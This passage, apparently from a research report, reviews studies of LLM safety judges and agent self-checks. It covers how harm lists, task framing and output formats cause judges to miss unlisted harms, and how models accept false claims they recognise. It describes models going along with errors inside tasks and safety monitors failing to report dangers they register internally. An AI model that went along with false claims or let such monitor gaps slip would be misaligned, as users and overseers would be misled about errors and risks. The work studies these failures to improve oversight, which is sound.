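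In one answer to a nodule-only request, Opus called the other finding "something I can't ethically ignore". Even when a stricter prompt forbade it to mention other findings or safety caveats, and said that doing so would count as failing the task, it reported the finding in 96% of cases. This fits the earlier evidence that Claude judges change their verdicts less readily than GPT judges when the policy changes. A developer who wants a judge to apply a custom list exactly may find this annoying, but the same tendency could help in a case like the grandmother's call.

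### Were the models just following instructions?

A model that reports only the nodule when told to has followed its instructions, and a critic could say much the same about the rib counting.

Shin replies that an instruction, to count the passes, also causes people to miss the gorilla in the ball-game video. On this view, following the instruction is what narrows attention, so it can't be a rival explanation. The paper cites a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. Shin adds that obedience makes the danger worse, because the more closely a system follows a badly chosen question, the more it leaves out.

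The point about danger is right, because a missed collapsed lung harms the patient even if the software followed its instructions. But the comparison with the gorilla leaves out the question experimenters ask after the video, which is whether people saw anything unusual. Those who missed the gorilla say no, although nothing prevents them from mentioning it. Shin's models gave only one answer, with no such follow-up, so the "report only" results are best read as scope restriction, and the experiment can't show whether any narrowing happened as well. Shin places the effect in what models report rather than in what they perceive, which is a more modest claim than the name "inattentional gap" suggests.

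The work-up results are harder to excuse as obedience, since a colleague asked to assess a nodule would surely mention a collapsed lung. At least one developer has a similar expectation of its model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user asked about, because the user probably wants the whole program to work. Opus behaved that way with the chest findings, but Sonnet and Haiku did so only about half the time, so writing the norm down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Shin suspects that developers give different weights to following instructions and reporting dangers during training, but the experiments didn't test this.

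It is unclear how far the results carry over to safety judges, and the study itself has weaknesses. One person designed it, ran it and wrote it up. The 64 chest descriptions came from only 16 parts, so they are less varied than 64 independent descriptions would be. Allowing for this widens the 95% interval around GPT-4o's rate of 8% from 2–14% to 0–23%. No clinician scored the answers. Haiku was both a subject and one of the two adjudicators, though leaving out its votes on its own answers changed no rate by more than five percentage points. In a small test, a second model with an open-ended prompt recovered every omitted finding, which at least confirms that the findings could be detected.

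The biggest difference from a list of harms is that a task such as "Work up the nodule" doesn't mention danger. A judge given five categories of harm is already checking for harm, so it may be readier to mention a sixth. But it might also treat a closed list as an instruction to report only those five. The percentages don't show which is more likely.

### Errors that models leave uncorrected

If a model detects a problem but leaves it out of its answer, its internal calculations might show that it detected the problem. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence with factual errors instead of dangers. They collected 300 requests that each contained a false claim, such as a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008" (it launched in 2012). They gave each request to eight models, both alone and as part of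 a routine task, such as writing a literature review in a set format with nothing extra.

The models corrected 80% to 99% of the claims presented on their own. But within a task, they went along with between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of the claims they had corrected.

Those rates depend heavily on the counting rule. Each claim appeared in up to ten versions of the task, and Chen and colleagues counted it as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any of them. A model that accepted a claim 20% of the time, independently on each try, would accept it at least once in ten tries with probability

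1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A separate comparison of prompts better estimates the ordinary rate. With the full task wording, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%. Both accepted less than 1% when there was no task.

The objection about following instructions is weaker here because some of the prompts didn't rule out a correction. Four models accepted 63% to 90% of the claims when simply asked for publication-ready text to put straight into a paper, compared with 10% to 26% without that wording. Lack of space doesn't explain much either. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 29% of claims with a 50-word limit, 40% with a 3,000-word limit and 15% with no limit, though the pattern was weaker in the other models.

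### Looking inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Chen and colleagues compared these states for 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they stood alone but accepted within a task. At the claim, the hidden states were almost identical in the two conditions (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction). The model also assigned the words similarly low probabilities in both (correlation 0.96). But at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, the hidden states for corrected and accepted claims differed clearly in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that the model registers the error in both conditions and that the task changes only how it responds.

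That conclusion goes further than the measurements at the claim allow. A model like this reads from left to right, so nothing that comes after the claim can change its hidden state there. In the published example, the instructions about format and scope come after the claim, and only a short introduction comes before it, so the two hidden states could hardly have differed much. Their similarity also doesn't show that either one represents an error.

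A steering experiment gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues used 30 other pairs to calculate the average difference between the hidden states that led to a correction and those that led to acceptance. When they added this difference to Qwen's hidden state as it wrote its answers, Qwen corrected or at least questioned 58% of the 134 claims it had accepted before. The added difference contained nothing about when Tesla launched a car, so the facts were presumably still available to Qwen during the task. However, all the test claims were false, so a model that had only become more argumentative would also have done well. Steering also lowered Qwen's score on a general reasoning test from 78% to 61%.

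Written reasoning can also show what a model detected. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pictures and tasks with an unmentioned flaw, such as an instruction to put away "the computer" in a room with several. GPT-4o identified the flaw in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases but in its final answer in only 17.7%. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's o3, at about 15 points. Four open models had almost no gap, because when they missed the flaw in their answer, they had generally missed it in their reasoning too. So a developer who reads a judge's reasoning may find some problems that its answer leaves out, at least with stronger models.

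### Dangers that don't reach the verdict

Two further studies apply this kind of analysis to dangers. Both use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states to find out what information those states contain.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous, to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model's answers flagged 45% of the hazards, while a probe separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.982. The researchers subtract one figure from the other to report a gap of 53 percentage points, but a hit rate and an area under a curve are different quantities. Converting both to d′ gives about 0.9 for the answers and 3.0 for the probe, still a large difference.

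Part of that difference arose because the keyword search that scored the answers missed some warnings. A refined version raised the hit rate from 45% to 73%. The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the other cases in both groups were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell the doctor's cases from the patient messages would reach an area under the ROC curve of 0.83.

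*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) comes closer to the judges this report is about, because it tests three specialised safety judges on records of agents using tools. It uses 180 pairs of records that differ only in the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent passes on a user's name and password. The safe version describes both fields, while the unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without explaining either, so nothing shows which field should hold the password.

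The judges' scores ranked the unsafe record above the safe one no more often than chance. But a direction in their hidden states, estimated from other pairs, ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the last layer, which produces the verdict. In a general-purpose model, the ranking accuracy fell to near chance when the same edit affected a tool the agent never used, so the measure wasn't just detecting badly described tools.

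The probe could still have been picking up a bad description of the tool in use, without the model recognising a danger. Probes in general can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model treats it as a reason for concern. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports a related but much weaker signal in Qwen2.5-7B, where probes predicted dangerous outcomes with at most 64.5% accuracy. None of these studies added or removed a list of harms, so they can't show that a list causes the loss of this information between the model's hidden state and its verdict.

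### The phone line again

An agent checks its plan to cancel the landline against five categories of harm and answers "safe". It has already read the call records, so its hidden states may well contain something about the morning call. "Registering" the harm could mean at least two things, and neither requires the agent to mention it.

| What the model has done | In the phone-line plan | What would show it |
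|---|---|---|
| Represented the fact | Its hidden states differ depending on whether the records include a daily incoming call | A probe for the call |
| Represented the fact as a harm | It connects cancelling the line with a loss to the grandmother | Reasoning that mentions the loss, or a probe that responds to the loss and not just the call |
| Reported the harm | The self-check mentions her | The answer itself |

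Shin's measure compares only the last row across two prompts. Suppose the agent mentions the grandmother when asked whether the plan is harmful in any way, but leaves her out when given the list. The gap for this plan is then 1, whether or not the agent made the connection when it had the list.

The list's position limits how it can affect the judge. Llama Guard's prompt puts the categories before the conversation, so they can affect how the judge represents everything it reads afterwards. In a self-check, the agent has often read the call records and written the plan before it sees the list. In that case, the list can't change the hidden states already computed for the records, but it can still affect which of that information the agent uses in its verdict and any reasoning it writes beforehand.

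A self-check has a different disadvantage, because the agent read those records while looking for ways to cut the household bills, a narrow task much like assessing a nodule. It may have represented the landline as an unused expense from the start, in which case removing the list wouldn't be enough to make it consider the grandmother.

A developer could not avoid the problem by ignoring the verdict and using a probe to read the harm from the hidden states, because the probe has to be trained on labelled examples, which have gaps too. Jiao and Anderson's best detector of this kind scored 86.2 out of 100 on average across six benchmarks when its training included examples from all of them. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested the detector on it, the average fell to 65.7.

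## How do closed-list and open-ended judge prompts compare?

Shin compared an open instruction with a narrow task. A researcher can test a list of harms in much the same way, by changing only the list. Most published comparisons also change the model, the cases or how readily the judge flags harm.

### A fair comparison

Suppose we want to know whether a list hides the kind of harm in the phone-line plan, where someone loses her regular human contact. We would collect plans that do this, along with harmless plans, and give them all to one judge under three prompts: no list, a full list that includes "loss of human contact", and the same list without that entry. If D is the share of the harmful plans in which the judge reports the harm, then

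narrowing = D(no list) − D(list without the entry)

We also need the full list, because deleting an entry can do two things at once. The judge loses the help of having the harm named, and it may also search less widely than it would with no list at all:

D(full list) − D(list without the entry) = benefit of naming the harm + narrowing

The benefit of naming is D(full list) − D(no list). Here is an invented example:

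| Prompt | Harmful plans caught | Harmless plans flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Full list | 85% | 15% | 2.1 |
| List without the entry | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |

Deleting the entry causes a drop of 45 percentage points. Losing the benefit of naming the harm accounts for 25 of those points, and narrowing accounts for the other 20. Researchers who compared only the two lists would find the 45-point drop and might attribute all of it to narrowing.

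The false-alarm rate helps distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter threshold. In the example, d′ is lower with the shortened list than with no list, so the judge has become less sensitive. If it had flagged only 3% of harmless plans with the shortened list, its d′ would have been 1.6, and the same 20-point drop would have reflected a stricter threshold.

The wording around the list also needs to vary. A judge prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) lists categories such as malicious uses and privacy, then tells the judge to use common sense and mark anything harmful, "even if it does not fit neatly into the above categories". Inan and colleagues wanted Llama Guard to consider only the categories in its prompt. A judge restricted to the list may miss an unlisted harm simply because it is following instructions, so the formula measures narrowing and scope restriction together. Following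 instructions is much less likely to explain a miss when the prompt also asks for unlisted harms.

Like the tests of policy wording, the experiment needs repeated runs and a control list with an irrelevant entry deleted. If the judge catches a harm in only 10% of cases under the open-ended prompt, a list can lower that rate by at most 10 percentage points, so testing that harm would reveal little about narrowing.

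### Naming three kinds of error

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared three judge prompts on the same cases and counted false alarms. The cases were step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about a picture and a short description of a situation. GPT-4V wrote sound explanations, and the researchers then spoiled some by removing a step that the verdict depended on (an omission), making one step conflict with another (a contradiction), or adding a detail that neither the picture nor the text supported (a hallucination). Since they had planted the errors, they knew the right answer for each case.

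The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three errors and asked which, if any, was present. The omission prompt told the judge to check whether a premise needed for the verdict was missing. The figures in brackets are d′ values, which were calculated from the published rates and do not appear in the paper.

| Prompt | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
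|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% (0.3) | 75% (1.5) | 82% (1.8) |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% (1.6) | 98% (2.9) | 99% (3.2) |
| Omission | 50% | 90% (1.3) | 82% (0.9) | 80% (0.8) |

Defining the errors helped the judge find all three kinds without raising more false alarms. The gain was very large for omissions, where the judge using the generic prompt could barely tell an explanation with a missing step from a sound one.

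When the prompt stressed omissions, the judge's detection rate for them was 11 points higher than with the taxonomy prompt, but it also flagged half of the sound explanations. Its d′ for omissions fell, so it was more likely to report them but no better at recognising them. For contradictions and hallucinations, d′ fell below even the generic prompt's level.

Park and colleagues write that the omission prompt "additionally" directs the judge to missing premises, which suggests that it kept the definitions, but their account of the test doesn't include the full wording. If the prompt left out the definitions, their absence could explain some of the drop from 98% to 82% for contradictions. The generic prompt is a safer comparison because it never included definitions. A judge with that prompt's d′ of 1.5 would find about 93% of contradictions if it lowered its threshold until it flagged half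 of the sound explanations. With the omission prompt, the judge found 82%.

The judge may also have recognized that an explanation was flawed but called a contradiction an omission, and the researchers may have counted this as a miss. Park and colleagues suspect something similar, since they think the judge over-applied the category that the prompt had primed. If so, the omission prompt impaired the judge's labeling of flaws more than its verdicts on whether explanations were flawed.

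The experiment is good evidence that naming a problem helps a judge find it. It can't show whether a list makes a judge miss unlisted problems, because the taxonomy prompt named every kind of error in the test. Testing that would require a list that leaves out one of the three kinds of error. Contradictions would be a better choice to leave out than omissions. Without a list, the judge found 75% of contradictions but only 31% of omissions, so its detection rate for contradictions has more room to fall.

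Asking an open question several times doesn't seem to replace a list. In a separate test, the researchers called the judge five times on each of 50 explanations per condition. The judge identified the contradictions in every call, but it missed 58% of the omissions in all five. Park and colleagues think omissions are harder because the judge has to detect something that is missing, whereas a contradiction is in the text. The grandmother's loss is partly of this kind, because nothing in the plan to cancel an unused line looks dangerous, but the plan leaves out the person who rings every morning.

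Park and colleagues also point out that a judge is more likely to catch the kinds of error the prompt's writer already suspected, but the errors that most need catching are the ones nobody anticipated.

### Agent records with and without a list

Yuan and colleagues compared their open-ended prompt with the one that names nine risk types, using the same 569 agent records, 300 of them unsafe. They published results for the four models that did best with the open-ended prompt. Each cell below gives the result without the list, then with it. The d′ values are again calculated from the published rates.

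| Model | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 90% | 48% → 70% | 1.1 → 0.8 |
| ChatGPT | 39% → 82% | 37% → 57% | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56% → 54% | 32% → 43% | 0.6 → 0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65% → 60% | 80% → 86% | −0.4 → −0.8 |

A negative d′ means the model flagged safe records more often than unsafe ones. The list made all four models flag more safe records. Only ChatGPT, which had done no better than chance without the list, got better at telling safe records from unsafe ones.

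A list improved the judge in one study but made three of the four models worse in the other, possibly because Park and colleagues defined their three errors, while Yuan and colleagues only named their nine risks. The safe cases also differed. The safe agent records are situations where something could have gone wrong but didn't, so they contain many reminders of the listed risks. A model told to focus on financial loss may well judge a legitimate bank transfer unsafe.

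The models wrote an analysis before giving a verdict, and GPT-4 scored how well each analysis of an unsafe record matched a human description of the risk. With the list, Llama 3's average score rose from 70 to 77 out of 100, although the model flagged slightly fewer unsafe records. The list apparently helped the model describe risks that it still didn't count as unsafe, an improvement that the verdicts alone wouldn't show.

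The 73 records classed as "miscellaneous" are the most relevant to whether a list narrows what a judge catches, because none of the nine named risks is meant to cover them. Yuan and colleagues don't split the comparison by risk type, so the totals can't show whether there was any loss on those records. The records may also contain little harm to miss. In the example the paper gives, the agent behaves well by asking for clarification before looking up information about two candidates.

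### Crossing out a category

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built a family of image judges and tested what happens when a prompt stops treating a category as harmful. The default policy had nine categories, such as hate, animal cruelty, and weapons or substance abuse. For images that broke the policy, the researchers rewrote the prompt to allow the violated category, which made "safe" the correct answer.

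They combined two results into a single score, so it takes some algebra to see how each judge behaved. Let P be the percentage of these exempted images that a judge correctly called safe, and A its balanced accuracy under the usual test. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2PA / (P + A)

Rearranging gives

P = (score × A) / (2A − score)

GPT-4o's score of 77.29 and balanced accuracy of 72.92 give a P of about 82%, so it still flagged about 18% of the images after the exemption.

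| Judge | Unsafe images flagged, ordinary policy | Flagged after the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 45% | 45% |
| ImageGuard | 83% | 83% |
| Llava-OneVision 7B | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 18% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 91% | 11% |

The exemption made no difference to OpenAI's service or to ImageGuard, a specialised image judge. It had almost no effect on Llava-OneVision, the general model that Helff and colleagues used to build LlavaGuard. After training on examples with exemptions, that model followed the policy closely.

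Interpreting this test requires knowing the models' ordinary detection rates. Llama Guard 3's image model called practically every exempted image safe, but it ordinarily flagged only 0.6% of unsafe images, so this result doesn't show that it followed the exemptions.

The judges that changed their answers were following the prompt's restriction on scope, since it explicitly permitted the category. A forgotten harm is different because the prompt doesn't mention it. The test in *LPG* comes closer to that situation because it deleted the rule that a sample violated without telling the judge. But neither experiment included the same cases without a list in a way that isolates narrowing, so neither can show whether judges missed a harm because the list narrowed what they looked for or because they lost the benefit of having the harm named.

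*UnsafeBench* (2024) describes training an image judge to allow unlisted harms, as Inan and colleagues did with Llama Guard. The narrowing formula could give a large result for a judge trained this way even if the judge detected every harm.

No published study appears to have run all three prompts on a judge of agents' actions.

### Harms caught under a neighbouring category

Deleting an entry from the list of harms may have no effect because another entry covers the same harm. Inan and colleagues gave Llama Guard 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labelled with its own categories. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a judge that ranks every harmful example above every harmless one.

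| Categories in Llama Guard's prompt | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Its own six | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's | 0.847 |
| OpenAI's, with descriptions and a few examples | 0.872 |

Llama Guard's own list had no specific guidance on harassment, graphic violence or sexual content involving minors, all of which OpenAI's labels include. Llama Guard did nearly as well with that list as with OpenAI's. Some of the missing harms must have fallen under the list's broad entries for violence and hate or for sexual content. The "criminal planning" entry is also a limited catch-all, since it covers crimes that don't fit anywhere else.

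Performance was lower when the researchers scored each of OpenAI's categories separately, which meant counting it as an error if the judge correctly called something unsafe but chose the wrong category. For example, Llama Guard didn't distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence.

This overlap helps a developer who only wants to block harmful actions, but it can hide the effect an experimenter is studying. If the experimenter removes "harassment" from a list that still contains "hate", the judge may flag the same cases as before, and the measured narrowing will be close to zero. The experimenter should record the judge's chosen category as well as its verdict, and at least some of the deleted harms should have no similar category left on the list.

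Training can encourage this sort of overlap. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 14 harm categories, some of which often occur together, such as fraud and illegal activities. Treating every unlabeled category as absent would have taught the classifier that an example labeled only "fraud" wasn't illegal. Instead, the researchers marked at most one category as absent in each harmful example, always an unrelated one, and ignored the other unlabeled categories.

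Other harms are not similar to any listed category. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks and found none for a child telling a chatbot that someone is hurting her. Child abuse appears repeatedly, but as material that a model must not produce or a user must not seek.

Egal and Taskin then wrote five messages in which a child discloses harm in different ways and sent them to six chatbots. When a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret, all six recognised the harm and refused. When a child mentioned her own injury in passing while asking for homework help, none met the same standard. They conclude that recognition depends on whether a message resembles something safety systems already screen for.

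That would be an important limit on how much a neighbouring category can help, but thirty responses are weak evidence for it. The message about the friend was also more explicit and asked for something the chatbot could refuse. The two researchers disagreed about the scores for six responses, all to that message. They didn't vary the chatbots' instructions, so the test can't show whether a different list would have changed the answers.

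### Different models, different prompts

Results from the 2025 benchmark BELLS seem at first to favour open-ended prompts. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked general-purpose models to classify users' requests as harmful or benign, with no categories and no explanation. They compared the answers with those of specialised detectors, including Llama Guard 4, whose standard list has 14 categories. Averaged over the benchmark's 11 kinds of direct harmful request, GPT-4 detected 85% and Llama Guard 4 detected 63%.

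The difference is weak evidence about lists because these are different models. GPT-4 had also helped to label the requests, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage. They don't report how many harmless requests Llama Guard flagged. Some of the other specialised detectors mainly look for jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), so their low scores on plainly worded requests have little to do with a list of harms.

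The results for individual categories are more revealing.

| Kind of request | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and discrimination | 57% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Disinformation | 47% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Privacy | 43% | 100% | 80% | 67% |
| Expert advice | 47% | 30% | 20% | 3% |

Llama Guard's list has an entry for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, the only category where it did better than all six general models. Each category had 30 requests, and Llama Guard's lead over GPT-4 in this one was just five. A request for expert advice presumably doesn't seem harmful unless a rule forbids it. The general models did much better on disinformation, where the nearest entries on Llama Guard's list cover only defamation and false claims about elections.

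The privacy result shows that an entry's definition matters as well as its name. Llama Guard lists privacy but defines it as a response containing sensitive personal information. One of the benchmark's requests asks how to track a person's location secretly and contains no such information. An agent's plan could also fall outside this definition if it exposed someone's data without printing it.

One specialised system, Nvidia's NeMo, used GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. It detected 86% of the harmful requests, about as many as GPT-4 with the plain question. But it wrongly flagged 18.9% of benign requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4, which gives d′ values of about 1.9 for NeMo and 3.2 for GPT-4. Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the older model would require testing GPT-3.5 with the plain question too.

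In a newer comparison, the specialised model did better. Iris Content Guard learned its 14 categories during training and is given no policy when it classifies a conversation. Ovalle and colleagues compared it with general models that received the same policy in their prompts. With each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the best general model, Qwen3.8-27B, caught 66.1%. The benchmark was made by Iris's developers, and the models differed, as they did in the earlier comparison, so this result is no better as evidence about the effect of lists.

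Holding judges to the same limit on false alarms would, however, be a good way to compare prompts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched Iris on the F1 score for requests, at 88.5% to 88.8%, but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the same limit. Two versions of a harm list could likewise have similar F1 scores but differ in how many harmful requests they catch at the same false-alarm limit.

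Yuan and colleagues suggested earlier that a longer list might help. The original Llama Guard flagged just one of their 300 unsafe agent records, while Llama Guard 2 flagged 74%. They thought this was partly because Llama Guard 2 had trained on 11 categories of harm and the original on six. But Llama Guard 2 also had more training data and a stronger underlying model. The stronger model probably accounts for much of the improvement, since the ordinary chat versions of the two underlying models flagged 19% and 54%. Both judges' prompts listed the same nine risk types, so only the categories used in training differed. Llama Guard 4's results in BELLS give no sign that adding still more categories was enough to catch up with general models.

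### One broad principle or several specific ones

An older Anthropic experiment changed the written instructions but kept the cases and the models the same. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed a language model a question and two answers and had it choose the better answer according to a written principle. They used thousands of these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers.

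One set of principles targeted five traits in an AI's answers: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risks, and insistence on having its own identity. The other set concerned only what would be good for humanity, such as which answer posed less of a threat to it. The two preference models were trained on the same questions and pairs of answers, so any difference in their performance came from the principles.

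On nine tests closely related to the five traits, the preference model trained with specific principles did slightly better overall than the one trained with broad principles. The broad-principle model nearly matched it on some traits but did poorly on self-identity, where it chose the less harmful answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A list was useful there because it isn't obvious that an AI's insistence on its own identity is bad for humanity.

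The order reversed for harms outside the list. The researchers tested the preference models on 500 pairs of answers covering harm in general, where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful. The broad principles produced the more accurate model. Among models trained with the specific principles, accuracy on these pairs declined at the larger sizes, as the models learned to recognise the five traits.

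Narrowing would produce this pattern, and only the principles changed between the conditions compared. But the setup is still quite different from a judge reading a list. The specific principles affected the preference model through training, and each choice used a principle about a single trait, so no model was given all five at once. The comparison also had no baseline without principles. Because the model always chose between two answers, the results don't measure false alarms on harmless cases.

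The model with the specific principles could still recognise some problems they didn't list. It recognised signs of narcissism and Machiavellianism reasonably well, though neither was among the five traits. It also did better on the crowdworkers' pairs than a preference model trained only to value helpfulness.

In 2023, the broad principles worked against the subtler traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Models have since improved a great deal, and Alloula and colleagues found that recent judges apply a standard definition of harm about as accurately when the prompt omits it. A broad instruction is therefore more practical now, at least for familiar harms.

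Kundu and colleagues concluded that specific principles give finer control over particular harms, while a general one can reduce the need for a long list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that a model has to use its training data to interpret a vague general phrase such as "good for humanity", and that developers may struggle to discover its interpretation before deployment. Developers can at least see from a closed list that it omits the grandmother's case, whereas with an open-ended prompt they have to test plans like hers to find out whether the judge counts a lost phone call as a harm.

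## Does a model judge stop looking once it has found one harm?

In the second version of the phone-line plan, the judge finds the emailed password, answers "unsafe: security" and doesn't mention the grandmother. Let D be the share of runs in which it reports the lost call. With the same prompt both times, satisfaction of search is

D(plan without the password) − D(plan with the password)

Berbaum's nodule experiments made this kind of comparison, but studies of language models rarely do. The answer can leave out the grandmother for several other reasons.

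### Answers with room for one harm

Some output formats and instructions keep a judge from reporting every harm it notices. If the judge can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", the password already makes the answer "unsafe", and the lost call can't change it. If it must choose one category, as in the *AgentDoG* labelling prompt, it has to leave out one of the harms. A developer who wants quick answers might also tell the judge to stop at the first violation. In all three cases, a judge that noticed both harms could give the same answer as one that noticed only the password, so the formula would show a large effect even without a lapse of attention.

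A judge may name only one harm even when its output format allows several. Llama Guard can name every category that a text violates. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label a collection of about 97,000 prompts. It named two categories in only 13 of its 25,997 unsafe verdicts on the larger part of the collection, and in none of those on the rest.

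Llama Guard may name only one category for reasons other than stopping at the first harm. Many of the prompts probably ask for only one harmful thing, and the researchers merged Llama Guard's categories into seven, which hides pairs such as violence and weapons. But the smaller judges that scored each category independently named two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts, while the one that wrote its verdict as text usually named one, as Llama Guard did. We don't know how many of the extra categories were right, because the test set allowed only one correct category per prompt, so a judge that named a second real harm would have scored lower. Cruz Filho and colleagues add that the single labels are not evidence that Llama Guard's answers were cut short.

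When a judge misses a second category of harm, the omission does damage if someone acts on the verdict. If the judge reports one harm per review and the agent fixes only that one, a plan with three harms needs three fixes and a fourth review before it is safe to run. An agent that deletes the password and continues without another review still cuts off the grandmother's call.

### One label at a time

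A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After it writes "unsafe: security", the next token can start another category or end the answer. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined this process in two sizes of Llama 3, using tasks where several labels could apply, such as naming the emotions in a tweet.

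At each step, the models usually gave nearly all the probability to one label and almost none to the others, including labels they wrote next. For the tweets, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the next one written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model.

These probabilities are for which label comes next, and they have to add up to one, so a 98% probability for "security" doesn't mean that every other harm has at most a 2% chance of being present. But they do make it hard to tell from the first label what else the model will report, and they looked much the same whether the model was about to stop or add another label. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models classify one label at a time instead of weighing all the labels together.

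The second label was also less accurate than the first, on average. The models tended to write the most likely label first, so the second would be less accurate even if the first had no influence on it. The lower accuracy is therefore not enough to show satisfaction of search.

Each prompt contained ten examples, and the share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of examples with several labels. A developer whose sample verdicts each name only one harm may be training the judge to do the same.

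Ma and colleagues also used probes to test whether the model's hidden state at the first label already contained the later ones. For the larger instruction-trained model on one emotion dataset, the probes predicted all the labels the model wrote with an F1 score of 0.86, but those after the first with a score of only 0.44. On the tweets the scores were 0.84 and 0.76, so there the hidden state contained much of the rest of the answer. The probes read only the last layer, and earlier layers may have contained more.

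A classifier that doesn't write out its verdict doesn't have to name harms one after another. The Iris classifier from Ovalle and colleagues gives each of its categories an independent score in a single pass. *Koa-decision* (2026) also scores every label at once, but its scores are shares of a fixed total, so strong evidence of a leaked password would lower the score for the lost call.

Models also tend to choose too few answers when the prompt lists all the options. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 "select all that apply" questions, some of them about kinds of toxic language. The prompt said that every question had at least two right answers. Llama 3.1 70B chose about one answer too few on average, and the shortfall generally grew with the number of right answers. The better models came much closer to the right number. GPT-4.1 chose only 0.04 too few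 on average, though it chose exactly the right set just 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues ran a test that resembles taking the password out of the plan. They split each question into several, each of which kept one right answer and dropped the others. Averaged over three models, the share of questions answered completely correctly rose from 33.0% to 45.5%. However, splitting the questions also revealed that exactly one option was right in each. When the researchers left the questions whole and stated the number of right answers, the score was higher still, at 54.0%. The gain from splitting therefore doesn't establish that the other right answers had been getting in the way.

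### A suggested number of errors

Giving the wrong number of right answers can lower the score. It fell to 27.3% when Xu and colleagues gave the average across the benchmark instead of the number for each question.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested more directly how a suggested number affects the number of errors a model reports. Six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English, each with three to seven errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. A model that always matched the stated number would report four more errors per passage with the first prompt than with the second.

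| Model | Average error in the count, no number given | Extra errors reported with the higher number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 too many | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3 too many | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 too many | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 too many | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 too few | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 too few | 0.1 |

GPT-4o found one of the four errors in one passage when it wasn't told how many there were. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five others that Yang considers unsupported, four of them about spaces before punctuation. It still missed the other three real errors. The text may have contained some odd spacing, because Claude Haiku also reported spacing problems in another passage without being given a number. That passage also had four errors, and Haiku reported 11 errors when given no number and two when told there were two.

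The number in the prompt had little effect on the Gemini models, but they reported too few errors under every prompt. This general tendency to underreport may explain why the number had so little effect.

For the GPT and Claude models, the number seems to have worked partly by changing their threshold for reporting an error. Yang scored how well the models located the errors, using a measure that penalises false reports more than misses. All four scored higher with the low number than with the high one (0.44 against 0.33 for GPT-4o), apparently because they dropped many of their weaker reports.

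Yang can't distinguish anchoring, a pull towards any prominent number, from following instructions. The prompt presented it as a fact that the text contained "exactly" a given number of errors, so a model that treated this as true had good reason to keep looking until it reached the total.

A list of harms contains no such statement, since five categories don't imply five harms. A long list could still be a weaker cue, perhaps because the judge infers that most plans must break at least one of so many rules. The nine risk types in *R-Judge* did make all four models flag more safe records, but naming the risks might have had that effect however many were listed.

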